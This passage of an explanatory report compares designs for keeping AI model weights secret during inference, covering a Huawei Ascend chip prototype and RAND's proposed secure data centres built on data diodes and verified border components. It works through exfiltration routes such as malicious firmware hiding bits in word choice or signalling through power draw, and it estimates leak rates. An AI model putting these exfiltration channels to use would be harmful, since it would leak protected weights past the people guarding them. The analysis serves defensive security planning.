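The chip and its firmware must still be trusted, and the firmware is more than a few thousand lines because the control processor runs a small Linux kernel. Huawei signs the firmware, so a stolen signing key or a malicious release would defeat the design. The design also assumes the cloud provider has a certificate system for authenticating chips. A dishonest provider could vouch for a fake chip unless the certificates could be traced back to Huawei.

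Dhar and colleagues exclude side channels and bugs in the model's own programs that might copy weights into an answer. The host can also see the model's structure, because the runtime library uses it to create the tasks.

The prototype protects one model and one user per chip, but commercial services usually process requests from many users together. A company that wanted to protect only its weights could perhaps act as the single user and combine its customers' requests before encrypting them, but the customers would then have to trust the company with their data.

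The prototype protects only one chip at a time, which is a bigger obstacle for large models. An Ascend 910A has 32 GB of device memory, so a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter would need at least 16 chips. The links between these chips carry 60 GB/s, but the general-purpose cores encrypt at most 6.1 GB/s, about a tenth of that speed. The researchers acknowledge that splitting a model's calculations across chips would require dedicated encryption hardware.

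The conference's reviewers accepted the paper as a valuable step, but noted that the models were small and that the results would be hard to reproduce because the code would not be public. The researchers replied that larger models would need mainly engineering work and would have even lower overhead. This is plausible for a model that fits on one chip, but doubtful for the largest models because encryption between chips is slow.

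### RAND's secure inference data centres

The other designs all fail if the accelerator's firmware is malicious. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes special buildings for running trained models at SL5. It divides the system into strictly separated partitions and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Formally verified protocols control communication between the partitions.

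Suppose the accelerators are in one partition, prompts arrive through one diode, and answers leave through another. A small verified component in front of the exit checks each answer's format and size. Malicious firmware could still read all the weights in this partition, as it could on an ordinary server. But it couldn't open a network connection to an attacker, send data back through the entrance, or put a weights file through an exit that accepts only short answers.

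If a model owner contains the accelerator stack instead of trusting it, the secrecy of the weights depends on controlling every route out of the stack rather than on the stack behaving properly. The firmware, driver, runtime library and operating system then largely leave the trusted base for secrecy, but the diodes, the verified components, the separation between partitions, the building and its staff remain in it. The stack must still be trusted for correct answers, because a compromised accelerator could give false ones without sending out any weights.

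Containment can't reduce the leak to zero while the model produces useful answers, because malicious firmware could hide data in its choice between equally suitable words. If the facility produced 10,000 tokens a second and the firmware hid one bit in each, the facility would leak 1,250 bytes a second, or about 39 GB a year. A thief who received every answer would need about two and a half years to collect 100 GB, the largest effective size of a 1 TB model under RAND's tenfold discount, while one who saw only one answer in a thousand would need about 2,500 years. The exit therefore needs a low limit on output, enforced outside the accelerator's partition.

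Formal verification is more practical for a small component at the border than for a GPU's whole software stack. But such proofs have limits; the one for AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine, for example, assumes that the hardware is correct. RAND wants each component to have only the features it needs, and wants to carry the design from the initial concept down to the circuits.

#### Operating limits

RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends using the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

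*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from March, gives more detail about what appears to be an earlier stage of the same design. Comer works at RAND. The slides specify a system that runs only intermittently, for users who can tolerate delays, with fixed software, no networking, tight control over physical deliveries and as few people on site as possible. RAND's August proposal allows limited connections, though the March design might not have counted one-way links as networking.

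Comer and Young used STPA, a safety engineering method that derives design constraints from the losses a system must prevent. They repeatedly removed steps and features the system didn't need. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

These limits rule out most of today's AI products. A public chatbot has to answer within seconds, and its developer changes the software often. An AI agent that searches the web needs two-way communication with other computers. Fixed software is also harder to patch, so a known flaw could remain for a long time. The flaw would be harder to exploit without a network connection, but an attacker might still reach it through a malicious prompt.

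RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024 but now says secure inference data centres can be built with proven technology. The new design gives up the convenience of an ordinary online service, which probably explains part of the difference.

#### Criticism and builds

No independent review of RAND's design appears to be public. RAND says all its research reports go through peer review, but it organises that review itself. Comer and Young's slides quote an unnamed executive praising their method, but this isn't a test of the building's security.

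MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) raises a problem that applies to RAND's design, though it doesn't review that design. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, considers how countries might verify an agreement on the use of AI chips by intercepting a data centre's traffic, and concludes that the interception must cover all or almost all communication. Malicious accelerators might, for example, signal to someone outside by varying how much power they draw, which a data diode wouldn't stop. RAND has an advantage because it is designing a new building and can plan the power supply, cables and shielding together, while MIRI considers defences for an existing one.

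No one appears to have announced a secure inference data centre or a prototype of one. RAND calls for detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim that the technology is ready still needs a practical test. Tests on a prototype could measure how much data a malicious accelerator can send out and how much useful work the facility can do under its restrictions.
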